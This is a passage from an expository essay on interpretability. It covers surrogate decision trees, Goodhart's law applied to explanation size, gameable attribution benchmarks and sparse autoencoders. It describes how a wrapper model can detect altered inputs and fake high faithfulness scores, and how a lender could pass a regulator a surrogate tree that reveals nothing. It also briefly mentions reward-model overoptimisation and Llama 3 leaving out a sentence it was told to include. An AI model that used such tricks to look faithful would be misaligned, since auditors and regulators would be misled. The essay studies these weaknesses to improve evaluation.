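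They think the difference is due to attention. People have to study the explanation to predict an AI's output, but they can make a decision by skipping it and accepting the recommendation. Always accepting it would have worked fairly well in this experiment, since the AI was right 75% of the time. People who saw explanations got 74% of the questions right, compared with 68% for people who saw only the recommendations and 46% for people who had no AI. In a small follow-up that fits this account, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which presumably made them pay more attention. Eight of them preferred the example plates, as in the proxy task.

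Buçinca and colleagues varied the type of explanation, not its size, so their results don't show whether small surrogates help or harm decisions. But the results are a reason not to assume that a tree people can simulate quickly will help them decide. A shorter tree might help if people are more willing to read it, but someone would have to test this on real decisions.

### The effect of size depends on the outcome

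The table shows what happened to each outcome as explanations became larger. It omits Buçinca and colleagues because they did not vary explanation size.

| Outcome | Study | Effect of a larger explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Fürnkranz and colleagues | Higher for two of four subjects, but for only one after the check on "and" |
| Judged comprehensibility | Allahyari and Lavesson | Higher for a familiar subject, lower for an unfamiliar one |
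| Acceptance by medical experts | Kononenko | Higher |
| Preference | Ramon and colleagues | Higher with six features than three, except for refused laptop loans (no significant difference) |
| Satisfaction | Blom and colleagues | Generally higher, but lower with unnecessary detail |
| Confidence in an answer | Steyvers and colleagues | Higher, even without better answers |
| Trust and self-rated understanding | Zhang and colleagues | Higher |
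| Decision time | Zhang and colleagues | Longer |
| Accuracy at classifying wines | Zhang and colleagues | Little or no difference |
| Predicting the model's output | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Worse when the coefficients are visible |
| Accuracy of price estimates | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Worse when the coefficients are visible, in an unplanned comparison |
| Correcting a serious mistake | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | No clear effect of size; seeing the coefficients made it worse |

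None of these experiments varied the size of a surrogate tree and measured whether people caught the black box's mistakes. The Cardiff study used trees of different depths, but the students were imitating an AI that was almost always right. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured whether people corrected mistakes, but they showed people the model itself. An auditor using a surrogate also has to cope with cases where the tree and the black box disagree, which are usually more common with smaller trees.

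## What goes wrong when compactness becomes the target?

The experiments with readers suggest that compactness and understanding are only loosely related. An algorithm that searches thousands of trees for the smallest one relies on that relation much more than an analyst who just reports a leaf count. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways optimising a proxy can break its relation to the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

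### Picking the smallest of 1,000 trees

The regressional form needs nothing more than an imperfect measure. If a proxy equals the goal plus noise, selecting for a high proxy value also selects for noise. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 candidate surrogates with equal fidelity. Across them, compactness and understanding are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.3 (an invented figure). The most compact candidate will lie about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean on compactness. Its expected understanding is only

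$$0.3\times 3.2\approx 1.0$$

standard deviations above the mean, and about one time in six it will be harder to understand than the average candidate. Searching a million trees would raise these figures to about 4.9 and 1.5, so a thousand times as much search gains half a standard deviation of understanding.

The winning tree is less understandable than a score of 3.2 suggests, but it is still a better choice than a random tree. Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect occurs with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a theoretical paper on artificial agents, calls it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because one can use Bayes' rule to discount the score. The discount doesn't change which of the 1,000 trees wins, but it matters when making a tree more compact reduces its fidelity, because the analyst then gives up fidelity for a full standard deviation of compactness and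 gains only 0.3 standard deviations of understanding. A size penalty that ignores this would be about three times too high.

### When does selection do harm?

In the extremal form, selection pushes the proxy to values where the old relation no longer holds. Piltaver and colleagues tested trees with 3 to 11 leaves, so their results don't support shrinking a tree to one leaf. Yet with a high enough penalty on size, the best-scoring surrogate is a single leaf that refuses everyone.

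Some recent mathematics deals with how far selection can go before it backfires. Write the measure as $M=G+\xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ the error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when the errors are normal. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. For a normal goal and error with variances $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_\xi^2$ and covariance $c$, they find that for large $m$

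$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M>m]\sim\frac{\sigma_G^2+c}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\xi^2+2c}\,m.$$

The numerator is the covariance between the measure and the goal. If the two are positively correlated initially, stricter selection keeps raising the goal, even though their correlation among the selected cases falls towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign.

They also construct a harmful case, in which the goal has an exponential distribution, the errors follow a power law, and the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is low. Here

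$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M>m]\sim\Big(\frac{\eta}{m}\Big)^{s-1},$$

where $\eta$ is the smallest possible error and a larger $s$ means a thinner tail. With $s=3$, doubling an already high threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter, and the goal eventually falls to its minimum. Thick tails alone don't explain this, because the goal falls even faster when the tail is thinner. What does the damage is the link between large errors and low values of the goal.

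Surrogates may well have such a link, since leaf count most overstates readers' understanding when a tree is too small to convey anything. The theorem doesn't apply to them literally, because it lets the measure grow without limit and a tree can't have fewer than one leaf. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimisation turns harmful, but they are concerned with general-purpose AI. An analyst with a surrogate has a much easier task, because there are only a few dozen plausible tree sizes and she can test several on readers.

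The causal form arises when someone changes the proxy without changing whatever made it track the goal. Simple lending rules are easier to understand and tend to produce small surrogates. Pruning the surrogate of a complicated model lowers the leaf count but leaves the model as complicated as before. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters grades, which does nothing for learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar case in which a model trained to score answers may learn to favour length if informative answers tend to be longer. Optimising for its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. Wu and colleagues' tree regularisation is less exposed to this problem than pruning, because it simplifies the network along with the tree.

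A party with its own aims can also exploit a compactness target. For example, a regulator might accept any surrogate tree with at most eight leaves and at least 95% fidelity. A lender could then add the black box's own risk score to the features and submit a tree with one test, "risk score above 0.5?". This tree has two leaves and perfect fidelity, but the regulator learns nothing from it. A less blatant lender could fit many acceptable trees and submit one that doesn't use an embarrassing feature.

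### Moving complexity inside a node

The risk-score tree is small because its one test hides a whole model. The same thing happens in milder forms without any intent to deceive. TREPAN, for example, allows m-of-n tests, so a node that checks whether at least three of five warning signs are present in a loan application counts as one internal node with two leaves. An ordinary tree that tests one sign at a time, stopping once it has found three present or three absent, needs 19 internal nodes and 20 leaves, because there are 20 different ways to reach that point. In general, an m-of-n test replaces an ordinary tree with $\binom{n+1}{m}$ leaves, so a 4-of-7 test replaces a tree with 70 leaves.

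The reader does almost the same work with either version, checking between three and five signs, or about 4.1 on average if each sign is independently present half the time. The single node is still easier to use than the 19-node tree, because "at least three of these five" is a familiar kind of instruction, and most people would surely prefer it. A count of one node therefore understates the reader's work, while a count of 19 probably overstates it.

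Craven and Shavlik anticipated the objection and reported a second count, in which an m-of-n test counts as $n$ symbols and an ordinary test counts as one. They compared TREPAN's trees with those of C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns directly from the training data.

| Data set | Nodes, C4.5 | Nodes, TREPAN | Symbols, C4.5 | Symbols, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 17.5 | 11.8 | 17.5 | 20.8 |
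| Promoters (DNA) | 11.2 | 9.2 | 11.2 | 23.8 |
| Protein coding (DNA) | 155.0 | 10.0 | 155.0 | 36.0 |
| Congressional voting | 20.1 | 11.2 | 20.1 | 20.8 |

TREPAN's trees have fewer nodes than conventional trees on all four data sets but more symbols on three, including about twice as many for the DNA promoters. Craven and Shavlik concluded that their trees were as comprehensible as conventional ones, but they used these counts as a stand-in for comprehensibility and did not test readers.

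Counting symbols is an improvement, but it gives the same score to tests that differ in difficulty. "Any of these five", "all of these five" and "at least three of these five" each count as five symbols. As ordinary trees, the "any" and "all" tests need only five internal nodes each.

An analyst could instead allow only single-threshold tests. That rules out m-of-n tests and the curves in Upadhya and Cohen's trees, but complexity can still enter through the features. A test on a debt-to-income ratio replaces many separate tests on debt and income, and the ratio is helpful because loan officers already use it. A test on a vendor's secret credit score looks just as simple in the tree. Counting nodes or symbols doesn't distinguish these features, so someone has to judge which ones the intended reader understands.

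### Averages that hide bad leaves

A size penalty favours splits that handle common cases, so a surrogate tree can have high average fidelity even if its predictions differ from the black box's for half the applicants in a rarely visited leaf. That leaf's rule still looks as reliable to a reader as any other in the tree.

Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2024), in *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, compared two trees with similar overall accuracy on one data set. The worst leaf of the tree built by CART was right for 57.1% of the unseen cases that reached it, compared with 86.5% for the worst leaf of a tree optimised for its weakest leaf. In another example, using the COMPAS data set on whether defendants re-offend within two years, one leaf predicts that defendants under 23 with up to three prior offences will re-offend, but 40% of the unseen defendants who fit that description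 did not.

These figures measure accuracy against true outcomes. For a surrogate, the corresponding quantity is the lowest fidelity in any leaf,

$$\min_{\ell}\;\Pr\nolimits_{x\sim P}\big[g(x)=b(x)\mid x\in\ell\big],$$

and reporting fidelity leaf by leaf is an obvious remedy. It costs almost nothing and would expose the coin-flip leaf above. An analyst can also optimise the minimum directly, as Nemecek and colleagues do for accuracy. Their method raised the accuracy of the worst leaf by up to 18.41 percentage points, and overall accuracy was at most 2.76 points below that of a well-tuned XGBoost model.

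Nemecek and colleagues achieved that overall accuracy partly by attaching a separate XGBoost model to each leaf. They limited the trees to depth 4, partly so that a tree fits on an A4 page, but the page doesn't show the attached models. They consider the tree's explanation valid whenever the attached model agrees with it, which is most of the time. When the two disagree, the tree explains an output that the person didn't get.

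The lowest leaf score is also noisy. Nemecek and colleagues required at least 50 training cases per leaf, and an accuracy of 80% measured on 50 cases has a standard error of almost six percentage points. The worst of 16 such leaves may have scored lowest just by chance.

The minimum fidelity across leaves can also be gamed by merging leaves. Suppose two neighbouring leaves both predict refusal, one with 100 cases and 60% fidelity, the other with 900 cases and 95% fidelity. Merging them gives one leaf with 91.5% fidelity. The worst score has improved by more than 30 points and the tree is smaller, but every applicant gets the same output as before. Nemecek and colleagues merge such leaves routinely and note that this can't lower the minimum. This is a sensible way to simplify a tree, but an analyst who reports fidelity by leaf should also report it for groups defined independently of the leaves.

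### New kinds of input

Testing every leaf still doesn't help if next year's applicants differ from last year's. Manheim and Garrabrant mention "overly parsimonious models" as a source of extremal effects in machine learning. A simple formula may fit well because the terms it leaves out are tiny in the observed region, but those terms can become important elsewhere.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained small transformers to close brackets in long strings with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The networks learned to do this almost perfectly, even for patterns of opening and closing brackets they had never seen, but they were right about 75% of the time when the nesting was deeper than 10.

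Friedman and colleagues then simplified the networks' attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier symbols affect a prediction. In one case, they compressed the vectors that control attention to as few as four dimensions. On familiar bracket patterns, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original. On unfamiliar patterns, it often failed where the original succeeded, so someone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated the original. The compressed vectors seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lose the finer detail that the network needed for new patterns.

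Another simplification forced the network to attend to just one earlier symbol at a time. This version matched the original on both familiar and unfamiliar patterns, but it erred in the opposite direction on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better than the original. Matching the original on one kind of new input therefore didn't guarantee matching it on another.

Friedman and colleagues found similar results for networks trained on Java code when they tested them on other programming languages, but not on more deeply nested Java. The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the same function. After they simplified one component, the network's predictions for such words matched the original's 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% of the time in a language it hadn't been trained on.

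These were small networks, and Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time, so the figures don't apply to surrogate trees. The reasoning still does, because a tree fitted to last year's applicants also keeps whatever mattered most for those applicants. The black box will label any input, so the analyst could include unusual applicants when fitting and testing the tree. Friedman and colleagues agree that fitting a simplification to a wider range of data may narrow the gap. But they point out that a feature can matter for new inputs and still account for little of the variation in the data, so a compact summary may drop it anyway. The analyst also has to guess which kinds of unusual applicant will turn up.

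### Equally small trees that disagree

Two surrogate trees of the same size can match the black box equally well and still describe it differently. If income and years in a job are strongly correlated, one tree may split on income and the other on years in the job. The reason given to a refused applicant would then be low income with the first tree and a recent job change with the second.

The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) cites research on TCGA, a collection of cancer data, in which different types of classifier reached similar accuracy while relying on substantially different genes. We can't use leaf count or fidelity to choose between such models.

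Some of the disagreement is sampling noise. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, note that a small change in the data can alter a split near the root and, with it, everything below. They reduce this noise by generating enough synthetic inputs to settle each split. At every node, their algorithm compares the best split with its rivals and estimates the probability $p$ that a fresh sample would reverse the choice. If $p$ exceeds the tolerated level $\alpha$ after $n$ inputs, the algorithm raises the number to about

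$$n'=n\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z_p}\right)^2,$$

where $z_p$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. If $p$ is 16% after 1,000 inputs, getting it down to 5% takes about 2,700. Close contests are expensive, since halving the gap between two splits quadruples the number of inputs required. Zhou and colleagues therefore set a maximum and accept the current leader when the algorithm reaches it.

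How much stability matters depends on what the tree is for. If a bank uses a tree to make its decisions, the tree explains those decisions even if chance determined its shape. But a tree that is supposed to reveal something about another model has to be reproducible. Bastani and colleagues' diabetes trees fell short of that standard because many of their tests changed from one run to the next.

Stabilising the splits doesn't remove the underlying ambiguity. If income narrowly beats employment, the algorithm will choose income every time, without showing the reader that employment would have done just as well. It also doesn't help when the bank retrains its model. *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) starts from the fact that training labels are often single draws from underlying probabilities. An applicant with a 10% risk of default either defaults or doesn't,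 and another equally likely set of repayment records could have produced a different model. A perfectly stable surrogate would then reproduce the effects of chance in the records.

Another response is to show the reader all the good trees. According to *VAR* (2025), a paper on visualising such sets, algorithms can now list every near-optimal decision tree for a problem, and researchers have built interactive tools for exploring them. This helps an analyst who wants to know whether every good tree relies on income. But a customer who was supposed to get one small tree won't want several hundred, and summarising them again requires deciding what to leave out.

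### Tests that the conclusion does not need

A small tree can also give needlessly long reasons. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2023), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, discuss a published tree for diagnosing a severe form of meningitis. One path to a positive diagnosis tests the patient's age, small spots of bleeding under the skin, a stiff neck, vomiting and the geographical zone. Only the age and zone tests matter, because any patient over five years old from one particular zone gets the diagnosis, whatever the symptoms. A doctor reading the whole path would probably assume the symptoms played a part, and could miss this alarming fault.

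Izza and colleagues define an explanation as a set of features whose values guarantee the output whatever the other features are, and which loses that guarantee if any feature is removed. To find one, an algorithm starts with the features on a path and tries dropping each in turn. It keeps a feature if dropping it would make a path with a different output possible. This takes little computation for a tree.

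The definition reverses one of the earlier comparisons between the two loan trees. The loan tree averages 2 distinct features per path and the chain 2.25, but removing redundant features lowers these averages to 1.8 for the loan tree and 1.5 for the chain. The chain refuses anyone who has too much debt, too short a time in the job or too low an income, so one of these is always enough to explain a refusal. Only approval requires all three features.

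Minimising size does not prevent redundancy. Izza and colleagues proved that even in a tree of the smallest possible size, a path can test every feature when one would be enough. On a tic-tac-toe data set, two optimal-tree algorithms each produced a tree in which 75% of paths contained redundant features. Izza and colleagues suggest training trees to offer simple explanations instead of targeting depth or size.

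One defence of small trees is that software can remove the redundancy afterwards. *No silver bullet* (2023), which extends the redundancy argument to rule lists, accepts this as a good reason to use such models. Computing a minimal explanation for a rule list is hard in theory, but existing methods do this efficiently in practice.

With a surrogate, however, the guarantee covers only the tree's output. In the loan tree, an income of at most 30k is enough for a refusal, so the software can drop the employment test from a path that ends in refusal. The shortened rule then also covers low earners with five years or less in their job, whom the tree sends to a different leaf. If the surrogate matches the black box less often in that second leaf, the shortened rule is less reliable than the original leaf's fidelity suggests, and the analyst has to measure fidelity again for the shortened rule.

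## Can benchmarks for feature attributions be gamed?

A feature attribution, like a surrogate tree, is a way to explain a black box. It scores each part of an input by its importance to the output. If a model labels film reviews as positive or negative, the parts are words or word fragments (tokens), and the reader usually sees the highest-scoring ones highlighted. LIME produces such scores. The size of the explanation is the number of highlighted words.

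Researchers don't know which words a neural network relied on, so they test an attribution by altering the text and measuring how the model's confidence changes. People can also raise scores on these tests without improving any explanation, even though the tests are meant to measure faithfulness itself and so should be a better target than a leaf count.

### Deleting the highlighted words, or keeping only them

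The two most popular scores come from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. Write $f(x)$ for the model's confidence in the label it predicts for a text $x$, $e$ for the highlighted words and $x\setminus e$ for the text without them. Then

$$\mathrm{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus e),\qquad \mathrm{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(e).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence after deleting the highlighted words, and it should be large if those words matter. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those words, and it should be small. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness gives a combined score of $f(e)-f(x\setminus e)$, which can't exceed 1.

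Suppose a model is 95% confident that "The acting is superb" is positive. The other confidences in this example are also invented.

| Highlighted | Confidence without these words | Confidence with only these words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| superb | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| acting, superb | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| All four words | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

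Highlighting "superb" correctly scores higher than highlighting "The", but highlighting the whole sentence scores highest, although it gives the reader no information. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) shows the same loophole in a test of explanations written by language models, where repeating the entire input earns a perfect score.

Benchmarks therefore have to control the number of highlighted words. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) highlights the top 10% of tokens. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) ranks all the words and averages each score over every possible cut-off, from no words to all of them. If the ranking is "superb", "acting", "is", "The", the averages are 0.35 for comprehensiveness and about 0.10 for sufficiency. An explanation can no longer improve its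 scores by highlighting more words, because every explanation has to rank the whole sentence. But the average also no longer reflects how many words a person would have to read.

### Better scores for the same explanations

Hsia and colleagues raised both scores by changing how the model responds to altered text. They trained a second network, the case detector, to recognise whether a text is an ordinary review, the highlighted words on their own, or what is left after someone deletes them. For the altered texts, it also has to work out which label the model predicted for the full review. They then put a wrapper around the original model that does one of three things:

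- It passes an ordinary review to the original model and returns its output.
- If it receives only the highlighted words, it reports a confidence of 1 in the predicted label.
- If it receives the leftover text, it reports a confidence of 0 in that label.

With "superb" highlighted, the wrapper would give the invented sentence a comprehensiveness of 0.95 and a sufficiency of −0.05, for a combined score of 1. The sentence's label and the highlighted word would stay the same.

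The table shows the combined scores for film reviews and for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Integrated gradients and attention are two common sources of attributions, and the random explanations highlight words without using the model.

| Explanation | Reviews, original | Reviews, wrapped | BoolQ, original | BoolQ, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
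| LIME | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Random | −0.05 | 0.77 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

With the wrapper, random words scored better than any real method did without it. Most of the gain came from comprehensiveness, which rose by an average of 0.59 on the reviews and 0.63 on BoolQ. The original model was still 77.7% confident on average after the highlighted words were removed from a review, so its confidence could fall much further. It was already 85.8% confident when given only the highlighted words, so sufficiency had less room to improve.

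The model's F1 score on ordinary inputs stayed the same on two data sets. On two others it fell slightly, by up to 1.5 points, presumably because the case detector sometimes misclassified ordinary text as altered.

### Why altered text makes this possible

Training on complete reviews hardly constrains how a model responds to fragments such as "The acting is" or a scattered tenth of a review's words, because ordinary reviews don't look like that. Fragments are also easy to recognise, so the wrapper can change the model's response to them without making it less accurate on ordinary reviews.

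Deletion tests can mislead even when nobody is gaming them. If a model's confidence falls after some words are deleted, it may have lost important evidence or it may be responding erratically to the strange text that remains, and the test can't distinguish the two.

The score accurately describes how the wrapped model treats fragments, since the model does lose all confidence when the highlighted words are removed. But a reader wants to know why the model labelled a complete review as positive, and the wrapper does not change how the model does that.

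### An evaluator trained on incomplete text

EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues proposed in 2021, tries to avoid the problem by using a separate model as the judge. The judge is trained to predict the true labels from texts with random words masked, so that it can handle incomplete text. It is then given only the highlighted words. If it predicts the labels much less accurately than the original model, the choice of highlighted words may be encoding the answer. In an extreme case, a system highlights a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one, and predicts the label from the punctuation mark alone. The judge can't do this, because the masks in its training data were random and didn't depend on the label.

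Hsia and colleagues gamed this test too. For each review, they took the model's predicted label and highlighted the words most typical of that label in the training data. Because the method uses nothing from the model except its prediction, it would highlight words like "superb" even if the model ignored them, and a reader might well find them plausible. With one token highlighted, the judge was right 61.5% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the original model, so the test would detect the trick. With ten tokens the judge reached 83.7%, within the 10% margin they allowed, and with a hundred it reached 92.4%.

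Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) partly defend EVAL-X in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. They define an explanation as encoding the label if the choice of which features to show reveals more about the label than the features themselves do, and they prove that the explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. Their proof concerns a score based on the judge's probabilities, while Hsia and colleagues used the judge's accuracy and a related ranking measure, so the results don't contradict each other.

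However, the guarantee can fail when the explanation's size is limited. Puli and colleagues describe patients with chest pain, for whom a blood test determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is informative about survival. In a simplified version that uses the probabilities from their mathematical example, each result is equally likely to be good or bad, and the relevant image predicts the outcome correctly 90% of the time. This gives the following EVAL-X scores, where values closer to zero are better.

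| Explanation shows | Items | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|---|
| The blood test and the relevant image | 2 | −0.33 |
| Only the relevant image | 1 | −0.44 |
| Always the heart scan | 1 | −0.61 |
| Always the blood test | 1 | −0.69 |

Without a limit on size, the complete explanation scores best. If explanations may contain only one item, the best-scoring one shows an image chosen using the blood test but omits the blood test itself. A doctor who saw it would not know why the heart scan mattered for one patient and the X-ray for another. A cap on size, meant to help the reader, therefore makes the misleading explanation score best. The same thing happened with REAL-X, a method that learns which features to show. When Puli and colleagues restricted it to one feature in a simulation, it omitted the deciding feature in this way on at least 80% of inputs.

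Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding. They used it to score explanations of reviews by Llama 3, a language model. A closing sentence in these reviews could tell the reader to swap two adjectives. In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 selected the right adjective but left out the closing sentence, despite instructions to include every word it had used. STRIPE-X detected this, but it relies on trained models to estimate the penalty, and Puli and colleagues warn that poor estimates can distort the score.

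### Searching for the best-scoring explanation

Zhou and Shah draw a different conclusion about optimising these scores. They suggest that if comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, researchers could search for the explanation that scores best, instead of inventing a method like LIME and hoping it scores well.

Zhou and Shah studied a sentiment classifier on sentences with an average of 19 words. Nineteen words can be ranked in about $10^{17}$ ways, too many to try, so they used beam search. The algorithm first tries each word as the most important and keeps the 100 options with the best combined score. It extends each of these with every possible second word, again keeps the best 100, and continues until it has ranked the whole sentence. This took 4.37 seconds per explanation, slightly less than LIME. Keeping only one option at each step took 0.38 seconds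 and still beat LIME's combined score.

Goodhart's law is a concern here because a search might find rankings that exploit the formula, or the model's odd reactions to particular fragments, but reveal little about how the model works. Zhou and Shah therefore tested their explanations on four scores that the search had not optimised. The table compares their explanations with LIME, random rankings and occlusion, which scores a word by how much the model's confidence falls when only that word is removed.

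| Score | Better if | Search | LIME | Occlusion | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (optimised) | Higher | 0.740 | 0.682 | 0.509 | 0.218 |
| Sufficiency (optimised) | Lower | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.212 |
| Labels that flip when the top word goes | Higher | 25.0% | 25.5% | 26.4% | 3.4% |
| Share of words to delete before the label flips | Lower | 25.2% | 28.1% | 40.6% | 72.3% |
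| Deletion rank correlation | Higher | 0.438 | 0.527 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| Insertion rank correlation | Higher | 0.423 | 0.342 | 0.396 | 0.599 |

Occlusion has an unfair advantage on two of these scores. It defines a word's score as the effect of deleting that word, which is the effect deletion rank correlation compares scores with, and it picks the top word by the same effect. Allowing for this, the searched explanations did well on three of the four extra scores. Zhou and Shah also added random noise to the rankings, since a ranking that depended on a few unusual model responses should get worse very quickly. The searched rankings got worse only slightly faster than the others on two scores, and Zhou and Shah conclude that any overfitting to the model is slight.

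### Why random rankings came first

Random rankings beat every real method on insertion rank correlation, and the search came fifth out of seven. This score is computed by adding words to an empty text, from least to most important, on the assumption that the model's confidence should rise steadily.

The assumption fails for mixed reviews. In "Dull plot, superb acting", "dull" counts against a positive label, so a good attribution puts it at the bottom of the ranking. The test then adds it first, and confidence in "positive" drops before it recovers. The better a ranking separates supporting words from opposing ones, the deeper this dip and the worse the score. A random ranking mixes the two kinds of word, so confidence rises more evenly on average.

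Zhou and Shah conclude that the score is flawed, and their argument is convincing because it follows from how the score works. But they found the flaw only because random rankings were among the candidates. If they had compared only real methods, vanilla gradients would have come first with 0.521, which would have looked like an ordinary result.

### When do other scores help?

Zhou and Shah searched for better explanations of a fixed model, whereas Hsia and colleagues changed the model and kept the explanations the same. Optimising a deletion score can therefore be reasonable if the analyst can change only the explanation. It is unsafe if whoever is being scored also supplies the model, as a company on a public leaderboard or a lender reporting to a regulator might. Deletion scores offer no protection against this adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

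Good results on other scores are also weaker evidence than they appear. All six scores in the table assume that removing an important word should change the output a lot, and all six test this by feeding fragments to the same model. Good results on several of them can show that an explanation doesn't merely exploit one formula, but any error that comes from the fragments affects all six. Hsia and colleagues didn't try their wrapper on the flip scores. The wrapper would probably do well whenever its detector recognised the fragments, because it makes the model change its label as soon as the highlighted words are removed.

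A better check uses information that the explanation method doesn't have. Zhou and Shah assigned random labels to sentences and then planted words that revealed the labels, so a model could be accurate only by using those words. When they planted single words, the searched explanations found all of them, as did LIME and occlusion in most versions. When they planted whole sentences in one class only, the search put 92% of the planted words at the top of its ranking, the best result of any method. When they replaced common words, for example by using "the" in one class and "a" in the other, the search scored 54% to 60%, and SHAP, another popular method, did better. These results are respectable, but the search doesn't keep the large lead it had on comprehensiveness. Researchers can plant only fairly simple clues, so the test covers a narrow range of things a model might do.

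### What has changed since?

Researchers still use both ERASER scores. For example, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) computes them at cut-offs from 10% to 50% of tokens to test whether removing parts of a language model affects its explanations.

*ICE* (2026) confirms that results depend heavily on how the test alters the text. Whether words were deleted or replaced with other text changed results by up to 44 percentage points. Of 56 English set-ups that used deletion, 18 were "anti-faithful" against a random baseline, which seems to mean that the highlighted words mattered less than random ones. Replacement is also imperfect, because the new words may carry some of the same information as the old ones. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd attribution for images, can outscore leading methods, and describes the problem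 of altered inputs as unsolved.

One fix is to train the model on incomplete inputs. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the model on randomly masked inputs and never removes more during the test than it did in training. Hsia and colleagues had already objected to an earlier method of this kind because a retrained model is no longer the one people wanted to explain. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this objection by masking inputs while fine-tuning the model that people will use, and adds a statistical test for whether the masked texts are still in-distribution for that model. This requires planning before deployment, so it doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished model.

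*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) corrects a fault caused by explanation length in soft versions of the ERASER scores. These versions keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, so a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text. On film reviews, random attributions kept 80 words on average, while most real methods kept about 20. Random attributions ranked second out of eight on soft sufficiency, behind only Huang and Chan's own method, which kept 62 words.

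Their fix raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words. For instance, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 keep 53% of the words on average, and their square roots, 0.9 and 0.5, keep 70% without changing the order. With the share held equal, random attributions came last on sufficiency for both language models tested, but on comprehensiveness they still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Most methods beat random attributions only when the share was above half, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to show readers a few important words.

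No single score has replaced the old ones. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes building a predictor from the explanations and testing it on new data. The resulting rankings of methods correlate only moderately with those of two established faithfulness scores (0.45 and 0.43). In *DocXEval* (2026), a comparison of explanations for models that process documents, two faithfulness scores had no correlation with any of the others.

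## Do sparsity scores identify useful features inside language models?

Feature attributions don't show what a language model does between input and output, so researchers have to interpret its internal numbers to find out. The sparse autoencoder (SAE), a popular tool for this, trades size against fidelity much as a surrogate tree does.

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that several of these studies use, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number often responds to several unrelated concepts, so reading the numbers one at a time explains little. Many researchers suspect that the model represents far more concepts than it has numbers. On this view, each concept is a direction in the space of activations, and only a few concepts are present at any moment. A sparse autoencoder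 (SAE) is a small network meant to recover these directions. Researchers call each direction it learns a feature, a different sense of the word from the features of a loan application.

### From an activation to a few features

An SAE first computes a strength for every feature in its dictionary, which may hold tens of thousands. Most of the strengths are zero. It then multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, which should reproduce the original activation. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write these steps as

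$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x+b_E),\qquad \hat{x}=W_D h+b_D,$$

where $x$ is the activation, $h$ the list of strengths and $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction. The columns of $W_D$ are the feature directions, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training looks for the weights that minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second adds up the strengths. Researchers penalise this sum rather than the number of non-zero strengths because that number, like the size of a tree, has no useful gradient. They also fix the length of each direction. Otherwise training could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

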